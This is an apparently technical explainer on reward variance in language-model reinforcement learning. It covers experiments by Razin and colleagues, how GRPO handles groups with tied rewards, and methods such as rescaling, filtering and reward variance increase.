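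The same reward model can also be flat for one policy and informative for another. If the example policy gave answer C half the time and A and B a quarter each, the variance under Model 1 would rise from 0.00027 to 0.061. Razin and colleagues conclude that benchmarking reward models without considering the policy can't identify the best one for training it.

### Testing reward variance

For their first experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing reward model as the true reward and to label pairs of answers. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the policy and pairs from a public dataset. They also compressed the score differences in the true reward without changing its ranking, to get a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. They put all the rewards on a common scale before training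 the policy.

| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

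The policy improved significantly more slowly with the compressed reward than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under learned rewards than under the true reward, and could fall.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, and the compressed reward strongly influences them. Among the five learned models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rose together, so we can't tell from those models which of the two mattered. The compressed reward is better evidence because it changes the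 variance without changing the ranking.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters with several language models of up to 3 billion. The best reward model depended on the language model. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise as much. High variance makes the policy learn quickly, including from the reward model's mistakes.

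### When every answer in a group gets the same reward

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Each answer gets the advantage

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, the normalized advantage is zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes the usual convention of setting every advantage to zero. The group's rewards then have no effect on the policy. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof of this and notes that any KL penalty still acts on the policy.

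Exact ties are common when a program marks answers right or wrong, because every answer in a group can get the same mark. A Bradley–Terry model rarely gives two different answers the same score, but coarse grades, such as RoboReward's five levels, could make ties common again.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests this case by training a small language model only on 190 maths problems that it had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

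When the reward barely varies, the other terms in the training objective can do harm. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The gradient from the task reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a bonus for randomness stayed about the same. These two terms therefore had relatively more influence on low-variance prompts. Their gradient doesn't depend on the prompt's content, and the paper argues that it pushes a model towards reasoning that sounds varied but could fit any prompt, which it calls template collapse.

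The proposed remedy is to rank the prompts by reward variance in each round and train only on those with the highest variance. This improved performance in planning, maths, web navigation and coding. The improvement supports the proposed explanation, but the filter also removes noisy updates from the task reward, so the penalty and the bonus may not be the only cause.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several other methods for handling uninformative groups. DAPO samples new groups to replace those with equal rewards, GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them, and RL-ZVP calculates advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token, which trains the policy on something other than the reward. *COPO* (2025) objects that filtering discards a large part of the data for small language models, because these models fail every attempt at many problems.

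Adding artificial failures to a group of correct answers is another way to get a non-zero advantage. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) works out what happens with G correct answers and k added zeros. The advantage of each correct answer becomes

√(k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k))).

With eight correct answers, the advantage of each is 0.33 with one added zero, 0.97 with eight and 2.8 with 64. This advantage grows without limit as more zeros are added, but it stays equal across the correct answers. The added zeros therefore make the policy repeat all of its correct answers more often, but give it no information about which were better. The paper warns that a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance.

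### Does rescaling help?

Multiplying every reward by 10 may not fix a flat reward. It multiplies the reward variance by 100, but Razin and colleagues warn that it also multiplies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the results. With a KL penalty, multiplying the rewards by 10 also has the same effect on the best policy as making the penalty ten times weaker.

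GRPO automatically rescales reward differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives the example of a group of eight answers in which seven get the same reward and one gets slightly more. The advantages are 2.47 for the higher one and −0.35 for the others, whether the difference is 0.001 or 1, apart from the effect of a small constant that many programs add to the denominator. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference.

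This division helps if the small differences are correct. In the three-answer example, GRPO would enlarge the gap of 0.01 between A and B, so a policy trained on Model 1 would no longer be slow to learn to choose between them. It would still rarely sample answer C. The limit that Razin and colleagues proved doesn't account for the division, so low variance may matter less under GRPO when it comes only from a compressed scale.

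If the differences are mostly noise, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the noise. Suppose B is really 0.01 better than A, but each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The reward model then ranks A above B in about 36% of comparisons. With groups of two, each wrong ranking produces an update as large as a correct one.

Consistent with this argument, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved performance when rewards were noisy and close together, as they can be with Bradley–Terry models. It made little difference in maths, where a program gave error-free rewards of 0 or 1.

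Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide by the group's standard deviation. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the three methods differ mainly in how they treat this standard deviation. A compromise in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps the overall size of the updates stable, but a group with tiny reward differences still gets small advantages.

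*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) follows up directly on Razin and colleagues. Its method maximizes the variance of the rewards in each group by pushing them toward the ends of the allowed range, while keeping their average and never reversing their order. For example, if four equally likely answers have rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new rewards are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.

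The variance rises from 0.0125 to 0.2075, but the two best answers are tied. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation as usual, the advantages change from 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16 to 0.86, 0.86, −0.67 and −1.05. The updates are no larger overall, and the policy no longer learns to prefer the best answer over the second best. Yang and colleagues report that their method trains significantly faster than ordinary GRPO. The example suggests that any gain comes more from the new pattern of advantages than from the higher variance.

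Razin and colleagues suggest training the reward model to separate preferred and rejected answers by a larger margin. Like rescaling, this could widen gaps that exist only because of wrong labels. An experimenter could check for this before training by scoring several of the policy's answers to each prompt with a few reward models trained from different seeds. If scores for the same answer vary as much between models as scores vary between answers, widening the gaps would mostly amplify noise.
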